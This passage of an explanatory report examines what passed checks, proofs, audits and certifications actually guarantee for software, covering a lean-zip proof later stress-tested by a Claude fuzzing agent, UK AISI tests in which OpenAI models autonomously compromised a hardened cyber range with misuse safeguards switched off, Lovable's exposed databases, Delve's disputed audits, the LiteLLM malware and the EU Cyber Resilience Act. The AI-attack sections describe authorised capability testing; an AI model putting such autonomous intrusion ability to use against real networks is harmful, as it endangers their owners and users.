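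Assumptions like these can hide a bug even in careful work. SP1 Hypercube is a system that imitates a RISC-V processor and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct, and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified the "correctness" of its core instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes an error in one of them, an instruction that jumps to an address that is the sum of two numbers.

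The RISC-V standard requires the processor to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero, so if the sum is 1,001, the processor should jump to 1,000. SP1 skipped this step, kept 1,001 and then rejected it because it wasn't a multiple of four. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, so it didn't apply to 1,001. The proof was valid, and a comment in the code recorded that the assumption was unproven. An ordinary test suite for RISC-V processors exposed the error.

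Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small, because compilers almost never produce such jumps. But a customer who read only the announcement would have expected the instruction to work.

### An AI-written program, proved and then attacked

One experiment combined a proof with an attack. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems says that, for any data *x* smaller than 1 GB:

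**decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x***

In other words, anyone who compresses a file and then decompresses it gets the same file back. This is a valuable guarantee, but it isn't mainly about security. An attacker who sends a malicious archive won't necessarily have made it with lean-zip's compressor, and the theorem covers only data that came from there. A "compressor" that did nothing, paired with a "decompressor" that did nothing, would satisfy it too. (lean-zip has other theorems, including some about the compression format itself.)

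kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports what happened when a Claude agent attacked the program. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of almost 106 million runs, and also used static analysers and handwritten attack files.

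It found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted the size stated in the file. A tiny archive claiming to be enormous made the program run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved nothing about this part.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, could reserve too little memory for a very large request and then write past the end. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct.

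The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs may not fully explain it. Lean prevents many memory errors by design, and Claude credited the language in its own assessment. Separating the two effects would require also attacking a Lean program that has no proofs.

The two bugs are also a good reason to use both methods. The theorem about compression could not have revealed the problem with archive sizes, which the fuzzers found without anyone specifying how archives should work. But even 106 million clean runs could not have shown that every file under 1 GB survives compression.

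### AI agents against a hardened network

AI agents can also attack whole computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests them on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range without human help in every completed run.

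| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

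AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI didn't plant a way in. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network.

Some of the test's conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their misuse safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The 23 successes all come from one network with one error, so they are strong evidence about that network but much weaker evidence about others.

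A network is also very different from a generated program because it includes many programs, along with user accounts, permissions and connections between machines, and an attacker may get in through any of them. AISI's result therefore doesn't show that AI-written code is insecure, or even that the weakness was in code. AISI also didn't report a conformance score for the network. The closest equivalent is the design review, which can't catch errors people make while setting up the network.

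The result suggests that software can become cheaper to break while still meeting the same standard. The median cost of compromising this network fell by 61% from one OpenAI model to the next, but the network's score on a fixed security checklist would have stayed the same.

Cheaper attacks weaken some controls more than others. Password hashing gets weaker as guessing gets cheaper, but a correct check on who may download a file stays just as strong. Cheaper attacks do make it more likely that somebody finds the one address where the check is missing. Suppose the letting agency's documents are worth $2,000 to a criminal, and finding that address costs $10,000 in expert time. Anyone motivated only by money is then unlikely to exploit the flaw. If an AI agent can find it for $200, exploiting it becomes profitable, even though neither the code nor the standard has changed.

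### What a failed attack leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a failed attack can be misleading. If AISI had tested only that model, the network would have looked secure, and more runs might not have changed that impression. But GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every completed run.

GPT-6 Astra had looked less dangerous in an earlier evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI used different targets, so their findings don't contradict each other. Still, a company that considered its network hardened could have been too reassured by Irregular's finding.

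Luck matters as well. If an attack has probability *p* of succeeding in each independent run, the probability that *n* runs all fail is:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ**

An attack that works one time in five will fail five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even 12 runs would all fail about 7% of the time. More runs make such a streak less likely, but they can't show what a more capable attacker, or the same attacker with a larger budget, would do. A report on a failed attack is therefore more useful if it includes the attacker, the date, the number of attempts and the amount spent.

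### Attacks on applications that passed a review

The most direct way to measure how much conformance to a standard such as ASVS protects AI-generated applications would be to review them against the standard and then hire penetration testers to attack them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study. Pourleyli and colleagues attacked single files that scanners had passed, BaxBench attacks complete back ends that nobody has reviewed against a standard, and the attack on lean-zip followed a proof rather than a standards review.

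A useful study would also have to attack the applications that failed the review. Suppose testers broke into 12 of 40 applications that had passed. If they also broke into 36 of 40 that had failed, the break-in rate would be 30% for applications that passed and 90% for those that failed. If they broke into only 12 of the 40 that had failed, the rates would be the same, and a customer couldn't use the review to predict which applications would withstand those testers. The testers would need the same time and budget for every application, and they shouldn't know which ones had passed, since they might give up sooner on an application they expected to be secure.

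## Passed checks and certificates at Lovable, Delve and LiteLLM

Incidents show how little a passed check can mean, but they can't replace a study of this kind because they come to light only when something has gone wrong. At Lovable, a control was present but didn't work. At the compliance startup Delve, auditors allegedly didn't do the work behind customers' reports. At LiteLLM, attackers got in by a route that even a sound audit probably wouldn't have closed.

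### Access rules in Lovable's applications

Lovable is a service that generates web applications from plain-language requests. In a conventional application, the browser sends requests to a server, which decides what to fetch from the database. Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) explains that in Lovable's applications, the code in the visitor's browser often queried the database directly, using a key that anyone could read.

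The key was public by design. The data's only protection was row-level security, a feature of the PostgreSQL database that checks a condition for each row before returning or changing it. A developer writes these conditions as rules called policies. If the letting agency from the first section kept its tenants' documents in such a database, the possible settings would be:

| Row-level security on the documents table | Who can read the documents |
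| --- | --- |
| Off | Anyone with the public key |
| On, with no rule | Nobody with the public key |
| On, with a rule that is always true | Anyone with the public key |
| On, with a rule that compares the user with the document's owner | Each tenant, for their own documents |

It takes only two lines to create a rule that exists and admits everyone:

```sql
ALTER TABLE documents ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
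CREATE POLICY "Read documents" ON documents FOR SELECT USING (true);
```

The first line turns on row-level security, and the second adds a rule for reading. The rule's condition is `true`, so every visitor can read every row. Replacing `true` with `auth.uid() = tenant_id` would limit each tenant to their own rows. The mistake is easy to make because the application shows an empty page when there is no rule, and adding `USING (true)` makes the documents appear.

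A better condition may still expose too much, because it applies to whole rows. Palmer points out that if a table keeps usernames and payment details in the same row, a rule that lets other people see the username also lets them see the payment details.

### 170 exposed projects

Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Palmer describes finding the problem on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. Changing one query returned the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. By Palmer's account, Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts about it and temporarily took the site down.

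Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. They obtained the list through the showcase site, which had the same flaw. Their script opened each project's homepage, recorded its requests to outside services and changed each one to retrieve all the data. It found 303 exposed addresses in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for paid services.

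The true share may have been higher, since the script looked only at homepages and never logged in. It may also have been lower, since some tables are meant to be public and Palmer doesn't explain how the scan distinguished those from private ones. Three of the six example addresses in the statement are functions, such as one that returns a Google Maps token, so a better rule on a table wouldn't necessarily have protected them. The projects were showcase entries from March 2025, which makes 10.3% a poor estimate for Lovable's applications in general or for those it generates today.

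On 24 April 2025, Lovable released a new version with a built-in security scan. According to Palmer, the scan checked only that a rule existed, not whether it was correct or suited the application. The two lines above would therefore have passed. Vanta's rubrics have the same weakness.

A month later, Palmer tried Linkable again. The rules now seemed to work for logged-in users. But when Palmer removed the part of the request that identified the user, the database treated the request as anonymous and applied no restrictions. Palmer could read the data and add a record marked "paid" without paying. Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained, had access rules that didn't protect its data. Palmer doesn't report whether the site had passed Lovable's scan, so this isn't a confirmed false pass.

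A tester can check such a rule by requesting one tenant's passport while logged in as another tenant, and again without logging in. Palmer recommends a similar manual test.

Automating the verdict is harder than automating the requests. `USING (true)` is the right rule for a table of flats to let, which anyone should be able to read, so a scanner that flagged every such rule would wrongly flag many tables. That may be why Lovable only checked that a rule existed, but a warning with the question "Should strangers be able to read this table?" would have been more useful to the customer than a pass.

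### Who was responsible for the rules

Palmer published the flaw on 29 May 2025 as CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public register of known vulnerabilities. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025).

Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data, according to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. This argument is about who should have prevented the exposure, and it doesn't contradict Palmer's finding that strangers could read the data. INCIBE's copy of the entry, last modified in April 2026, still included the note about the dispute.

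Lovable is right that only the customer knows which data is private. But many of its customers presumably chose the service because they don't write code, and they can't be expected to know that their application depends on a database rule. A passing scan makes them even less likely to look.

### Payment shops certified with known flaws

Lovable's customers could ignore its scan, but online shops that take card payments have to pass one under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a framework from the card companies. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), first presented in 2019, the researchers tested how reliable a pass was by ordering scans of a shop they had deliberately made insecure.

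At the time, every shop had to fill in a questionnaire about its own security and pass a quarterly remote scan. Only shops with more than a million card transactions a year might also need an on-site audit, so for most shops the remote scan was the only check that didn't rely on their own answers.

The researchers built a working online shop from OpenCart, a common open-source package, and planted 35 flaws in it. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them. Only the questionnaire covered the other six, which concerned stored data, such as passwords kept in plain text. The rules required a shop to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before it could pass.

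They then bought or trialled six commercial scanning services, four of them approved by the card industry's standards council. After each scan they fixed only what the service required, and they repeated this until the shop passed. A real shop could have kept the remaining flaws and still held a certificate.

| Service | Approved | Price | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws left after passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
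| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop without detecting the SQL injection flaws on its customer and administrator login pages or the XSS flaw in its customer profiles. Scanner 1 and Scanner 4 gave identical results because Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's equipment, so a shop could pay six times as much for the same scan.

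Some services also certified the shop even though they had found that its database was reachable from the internet, which the scanning rules treat as an automatic failure. Better detection wouldn't have prevented this, because the services had already found the problem. They may have passed the shop because a shop that fails can take its business to a more lenient scanner.

The missed injection flaws are partly excusable because a scanner usually has to send many malformed requests to find one, which can disrupt a live shop. The standards council told the researchers that this was a real difficulty. Four general web scanners didn't do much better on the application flaws that the card scanners had missed, though one of them, the free tool ZAP, found the injection flaw in the customer login.

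The study's summary slightly understates what the approved services detected. It says that none of them detected cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request, but the detailed results show that Scanner 2 detected this flaw and required a fix.

Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 real online shops with their own, less intrusive scanner. They found that 94% had at least one violation and 86% had one that should have prevented certification. This doesn't show that a scanning service had passed those violations, or that anyone could have used them to steal card numbers. The planted flaws are better evidence, because the researchers knew exactly what was there and could see each service certify it.

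These results are old, and people wrote the shop's software, but the same design would work for an AI-generated application and a commercial review against ASVS or SOC 2.

### The accusations against Delve

The card scanners did scan the shop, but Delve faces the more serious accusation that much of the checking behind its customers' SOC 2 reports never happened.

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the startup of faking the process in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026). The writer claims to work for one of Delve's clients and to have compared notes with other clients. Delve denied the accusations in *Response to Misleading Claims*.

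| deepdelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Delve gives customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. | These are templates, and customers have to review and edit them. |
| Delve writes the auditors' tests and conclusions for them. | Licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports. |
| The reports are practically identical for all clients. | Customers adopt a fixed set of controls, so some overlap is normal. |
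| Over six months, more than 99% of clients went through two audit firms that approved reports without real checks. | Customers can pick their own auditor, and the firms in Delve's network are accredited and widely used. |

Both accounts describe ready-made minutes and policies. By Delve's own description, the customer also receives a draft report before the auditors test the controls. The accounts disagree about whether the auditors then did any testing, and the templates and draft reports don't show which is true.

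Similar wording is weak evidence when it describes controls, because hundreds of small software companies really do encrypt their databases and require two-factor logins, but it is much stronger evidence when it describes results. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, deepdelver found that every leaked report used exactly the same language about how effective a certain security procedure was. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, whose title treats the accusation as proven, says 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical.

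ComplianceHub, a compliance website, adds that the reports for 259 organisations all gave the verdict "unable to test" for the same types of control. An auditor can properly write this when nothing happened that would put a control to use. If a company had no security incident during the period, for example, the auditor can't examine how it responded to one. But suppose each company had just a 5% chance of such an event. The probability that none of the 259 had one would be:

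**0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017**

That is about one in 590,000, assuming that the companies are independent and that the auditors looked for events. If the auditors had a policy of not testing those controls, the uniform verdicts would have an innocent cause, but a customer would learn very little from the reports. Delve's point about fixed controls is therefore not enough to explain the leaked reports. The reports don't show who wrote the verdicts or whether anyone intended to deceive.

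deepdelver's account of being a customer is harder to check. Delve allegedly gave the writer's company a public page that listed its security measures before it had done any of the work. The page mentioned a penetration test, although the company only ever had an automated scan, and exercises in restoring data that it never carried out. The price might have been a warning. Delve is said to have cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 and to have included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone on the test, that would be $30 an hour.

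The writer isn't impartial, and admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. This admission partly supports Delve's position that customers are responsible for their own documents. It also means an auditor who compared the policies with the company's practice should have found the difference.

Delve's next reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, took a different tone. Kaushik, the chief executive, apologised to customers and wrote that the company had fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped any automation involved in audits, and was offering every active customer a free new audit and penetration test. Kaushik still rejected the accusations as partly fabricated and partly taken out of context, and blamed an attacker who, he said, had bought Delve's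 product under false pretences to steal data.

The claim of theft, if true, matters for the writer's credibility and perhaps for a court, but it doesn't make the leaked reports any less genuine. The new audits could be far more informative. If Delve published the results, including the failures, they would show how many companies with a Delve-era report could pass a proper examination.

Delve later parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it, according to comments from Delve cofounder Selin Kocalar relayed by Infinity Compliance. The split doesn't establish that the audits were fake.

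deepdelver names Lovable among Delve's clients and recalls that Delve's salespeople mentioned it repeatedly. Even a flawless SOC 2 audit of Lovable would normally have covered the company's own systems and staff. The auditor would have had no particular reason to open a customer's application and try its access rules.

### How malware reached LiteLLM's users

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call models from more than 100 AI providers in the same way. It is downloaded over 95 million times a month, according to Halborn's *Explained*. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials through Delve, Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. Within days of the accusations against Delve, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys.

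The attack began with a different product, the security scanner Trivy. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* and Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* give the sequence, with times in UTC:

- **19 March 2026:** A group called TeamPCP altered the version of Trivy that projects run automatically on GitHub, so that it stole secrets from those projects.
- **22 March:** LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI, released version 1.82.6, the last clean one. Its release process ran Trivy.
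- **24 March, 10:39:** The attackers used a stolen token to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public library from which most Python developers install packages.
- **24 March, 10:52:** They uploaded version 1.82.8, adding a file of a type that Python processes whenever it starts. The malware could now run even in programs that never used LiteLLM.
- **24 March, 11:48:** Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the malware.

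They found it so quickly because the attackers had made a mistake that caused the malware to keep starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* describes this as luck and argues that better-written malware would still have been collecting secrets unnoticed. The actual malware took cloud passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines.

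This was a supply-chain attack, meaning that the attackers reached their victims through software the victims trusted. They uploaded their own version of LiteLLM and did not exploit a flaw in the original code, so it makes no difference here whether a person or a model wrote that code. Even a perfect review of LiteLLM's source code would not have protected users.

### What a sound audit could have changed

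The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that LiteLLM was breached because its audits were fake. Even if every accusation against Delve is true, a properly conducted SOC 2 audit would probably not have stopped the attack. The breach is also no evidence that the accusations are true, since the same method can work against companies with excellent auditors.

A conscientious auditor would have asked whether BerriAI scanned its software for vulnerabilities. The company could have pointed to its scanner, Trivy, and the auditor could have correctly recorded that the control existed and operated. Attackers then got in through Trivy. An audit also covers a past period, and nothing in BerriAI's records from before 19 March could have shown that someone was about to tamper with Trivy, which another company makes.

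Two controls might have helped. The attackers moved the labels that identify Trivy's releases to malicious code. A project can avoid following a moved label by using a hash to specify the exact contents it expects. BerriAI could also have kept its publishing token out of reach of the job that ran the scanner. A demanding auditor might have recommended both controls, but a company could receive a clean SOC 2 report without either.

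LiteLLM's certificates did not protect its users from the malware, but users had a simpler defence in pinning the library to a version they had already tested. If the letting agency's service used LiteLLM and properly met the rubric's item on pinned dependencies, an automatic rebuild on the morning of 24 March would have reinstalled the older, clean version. Without pinning, the same rebuild could have installed the malware.

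BerriAI dropped Delve after the attack and planned to seek certification again with Vanta's software and an independent auditor, according to a news item on Simplify's *Delve Technologies* page. A new certification should remove the doubt about whether anyone checked the company's controls, but it will reduce the risk of a similar attack only if BerriAI also changes how it releases software.

The compromise also affected companies that used LiteLLM. Mercor, which hires people to help train AI models, suffered a data breach through it and faced at least seven class actions by 23 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. ComplianceHub notes that one of the first, Deboni v. Mercor, names only Mercor as a defendant. Business Insider reports that another also names BerriAI and Delve, and cites a whistleblower's claims about Delve.

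Repeating the accusations in a court complaint doesn't make them better established, because a complaint only sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove. To succeed against Delve, the plaintiff would presumably have to show both that the audit was deficient and that a better one would have prevented the theft. The leaked reports can't settle the second point, which is difficult to prove because the attackers came in through a security scanner, a tool that a good auditor would have approved of.

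## What EU and US rules accept as evidence

SOC 2 is voluntary, so BerriAI could replace Delve or go without a report. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, is mandatory. It sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU and applies in full from 11 December 2027. In the United States, by contrast, the White House in January 2026 withdrew a rule that made software suppliers sign a statement about their security practices before federal agencies could use certain products.

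### Who counts as the manufacturer

The Act covers commercially supplied products that can connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. These include phone apps, desktop programs and smart door locks. A server counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for its development and the product needs it to work.

The Act doesn't cover ordinary websites or most cloud services that aren't part of a product. It would therefore not cover many of the web applications in earlier sections, including most of the Lovable projects that Palmer scanned. It probably doesn't cover AUMOVIO's car software either, because vehicles have their own EU rules.

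A manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even for free. A firm that sells code written by a coding agent fits this definition, as does one that sells code written by a contractor. The company that makes the agent does not fit it, because it isn't marketing the product. Anyone else who makes a "substantial modification" to a product and then supplies it takes on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part they changed.

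Developers who publish open-source software without making money from it do not count as manufacturers. But a manufacturer that builds their software into its own product must exercise "due diligence" over it, so the manufacturer is responsible for checking that software.

### The essential requirements

The Act lists 13 properties that a product must have where they apply, and eight duties for handling vulnerabilities. Among other things, the product must:

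- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market
- be secure in its default configuration
- prevent unauthorised access
- protect the confidentiality of data, for example by encrypting it
- process only the data it needs
- record relevant activity, such as access to data
- let users permanently delete their data

These requirements are about as abstract as SOC 2's. The Act mentions "state of the art" encryption, for example, but doesn't specify an algorithm or a key length.

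The rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities is more exact. The Act defines a vulnerability as exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", but its definitions don't explain what "known" means. On its own, the rule would favour a manufacturer that never looked for vulnerabilities. The Act counters this by also requiring "effective and regular tests and reviews".

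The two upload handlers that Opus 4.8 wrote in Vanta's study show how the requirements work together. One used a library with a published vulnerability. A manufacturer could hardly claim not to know about it, so it would have to update the library or show that attackers couldn't use the flaw in this product. The other handler let anyone download stored documents. If nobody had noticed, the manufacturer could truthfully say it didn't know, but the product would still fail the requirement on unauthorised access, which also covers unknown flaws.

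The EU has also published guidance on vulnerabilities discovered just before a release. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced the guidance, which has 67 practical examples, on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the authorities and outside assessors are expected to consult it.

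According to the law firm Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), the guidance lets a manufacturer weigh the danger of a newly found vulnerability against genuine reasons to fix it later, such as fixing other vulnerabilities in the same, slightly later release. Cost or commercial strategy alone isn't enough. "No known exploitable vulnerabilities" is therefore less strict in practice than it sounds.

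### The risk assessment and the technical file

A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks in writing. The assessment must consider how people will use the product, where it will run and what it needs to protect. It must also state which of the 13 properties apply and how the product achieves them.

If a requirement doesn't apply, the manufacturer must justify leaving it out. Vanta and Dora's team gave no credit for such items, which is less fair.

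The assessment goes into a technical file, along with a description of the design, the arrangements for handling vulnerabilities and the test reports. The manufacturer must complete the file before the product goes on the market and keep it available to the authorities for at least ten years, or for the support period if that is longer. The support period is the time during which the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, normally at least five years.

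The file also includes a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the product's components. The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the packages the product uses directly. Listing the packages that those depend on is optional. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the SBOM, but an authority can request it.

### When a manufacturer can assess itself

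The Act uses the word "conformity" for what earlier sections call conformance. Who assesses it depends on the product:

| Category | Examples | Who assesses conformity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not on a special list | Most products | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, smart door locks | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
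| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines) | An outside body, or a European certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, gateways for smart meters | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires it, otherwise as for class II |

Open-source products on the "important" lists can use self-assessment if their manufacturers publish the technical file.

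A manufacturer that assesses its own product signs a declaration of conformity on its "sole responsibility" and adds the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets the rules. Nobody outside the company has to read the technical file first. For most software, the marking will therefore rest on the manufacturer's signed statement rather than on independent certification.

The outside assessors are called notified bodies. In one procedure, a notified body examines the technical file and samples of the product, and runs tests or has someone else run them. In another, it approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. This second procedure is closer to an ISO 27001 audit.

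The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, much as online shops chose their card-payment scanners in the study by Rahaman and colleagues. But the Act makes it harder to seek out a lenient assessor, because the manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once and a body that refuses a certificate has to inform the others. The body can publish its evaluation report only if the manufacturer agrees, so customers may not see it.

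### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a product meets one, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under this "presumption of conformity", the manufacturer does not have to justify its own solution to each of those requirements.

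The presumption applies only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, and only to the requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product doesn't conform must still correct, withdraw or recall it.

The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes the standard as a set of generic principles for managing security from design to the end of a product's life. IBF Solutions lists its two parts as EN 40000-1-1, which defines the vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2, which contains the principles.

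The second part probably won't tell a developer how to store passwords in a particular app. *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes the draft's scope as general principles and risk management for all products. A 2025 document with the same title from DIN, the German standards body, adds that the draft contains no activities for specific product categories.

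As of early December 2026, the standard doesn't appear to confer the presumption. The Commission's announcement doesn't mention an Official Journal reference, and none seems to have appeared since. A company can use the standard to organise its work but can't assume that doing so satisfies the law.

More than 30 other standards are on the way. CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025) is a draft on handling vulnerabilities. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, put 17 more into its approval process in August, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026). A manufacturer may use other solutions if it describes them in the technical file, so the article's summary isn't quite right to say that vendors "will have to meet" these standards.

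Delays would matter most for class I products, such as password managers. If no recognised standard or certification scheme covers password managers by December 2027, their manufacturers won't be able to assess their own products and will need a notified body to do it. Manufacturers of unlisted products can assess their own with or without a standard.

### Reporting now, the rest in 2027

| Date | What applies or happened |
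| --- | --- |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for appointing notified bodies |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 18 November 2026 | Publication of the first supporting standard |
| 11 December 2027 | All remaining requirements |

The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty took effect on schedule. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Small companies must meet the 24-hour deadline too, but authorities can't fine them for missing it.

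The reporting requirements apply even to products that were on the market before the Act. The other requirements apply to those products only if somebody substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. An update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose or affects whether the product meets the 13 properties.

### A small firm with a coding agent

Suppose a four-person firm starts selling an app to letting agencies in January 2028. Tenants use it to send photos of their passports and payslips to the firm's server. A coding agent wrote most of the code for both the app and the server.

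The firm is the manufacturer. The server counts as part of the product because the app couldn't deliver documents without it. Collecting documents isn't a function on the special lists, so the firm can assess itself. Its file needs the following:

| Part of the file | What the firm supplies |
| --- | --- |
| Description | The app's purpose, its versions and the instructions for users |
| Design and production | How the app and server fit together, and how the firm builds and checks each release |
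| Risk assessment | What could happen to the documents, and how each of the 13 properties applies |
| Vulnerability handling | The component inventory, a contact address, a disclosure policy and a secure way to send updates |
| Support period | The reasons for its length |
| Standards | Those the firm applied, or a description of its own solutions |
| Test reports | Evidence that the product and the firm's procedures meet the requirements |
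| Declaration | A copy of the signed declaration of conformity |

A firm should keep scanner reports with its test reports. For example, a scanner might raise 30 warnings, of which four are real flaws that the firm fixes, 24 are false alarms, and two concern flaws that no attacker can reach. The firm should record why it left the other 26 alone. Freshfields reports that ENISA recommends recording each decision on a vulnerability, with a named owner and a review date.

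A clean scanner report would be easier to file, but it might show less because scanners often pass vulnerable programs. A much better report would give the result of a test in which someone logged in as one tenant and tried to open another tenant's passport. The Act doesn't name this test, so the firm will probably run it only if its risk assessment includes the danger of tenants seeing each other's documents. If the coding agent also wrote the risk assessment and overlooked that danger, the tests could easily have the same gap. The file would then be complete and consistent even though any tenant could still read the others' documents.

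Mistakes can also go unnoticed in the inventory. Tools often build it from the packages that a project declares, which leaves out a library whose source code the agent copied into the project, or a script that the server downloads when it starts. The firm could build a second inventory from the finished product and investigate any differences.

A correct inventory that covered only top-level dependencies would list `bcrypt` but not the vulnerable build tools that came with it in Andročec's experiment. The firm remains responsible for vulnerabilities in all of the product's components, so it may need a fuller inventory than the legal minimum.

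Kemper's *Bad vibes for vibe coding?* warns that language models sometimes refer to packages that don't exist, and that attackers can publish malware under the invented names. An inventory would list such a package accurately, but somebody would still have to check whether it was legitimate.

The coding agent doesn't belong in the inventory because it isn't part of the product, and the Act doesn't explicitly require the firm to disclose that it used one. But the file must contain the necessary information about how the firm developed the product and validated its production process. A careful firm would therefore describe what the agent did and who reviewed its work.

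### The SSDF and its supplement for AI models

The CRA file covers one product, whereas NIST's SSDF covers how an organisation develops software. An organisation compares its current work with the framework's practices, identifies any gaps, and plans how to close them. NIST recommends considering cost, feasibility and risk when choosing which practices to use. The framework has no score or pass mark for the resulting code, so a company could have a sound review process and still release the open document download.

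In July 2024 NIST published SP 800-218A, a supplement to the SSDF called *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It adds practices for developing AI models and does not cover code written by AI, so it is meant for a company like Anthropic when it builds Claude. A firm that uses Claude to write a tenants' app would follow the ordinary SSDF.

NIST calls the supplement a "community profile", a version of the SSDF adapted to a particular use. Other organisations can write profiles too, so an industry group could produce one for AI-written code. In April 2026 NIST knew of no profiles from outside the agency.

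NIST is also revising the SSDF. *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST slides describe two new practices, one on continuously improving the development process and one on reliable software updates. NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March, but its project page still listed version 1.1 as final in mid-April.

### The withdrawn US attestation

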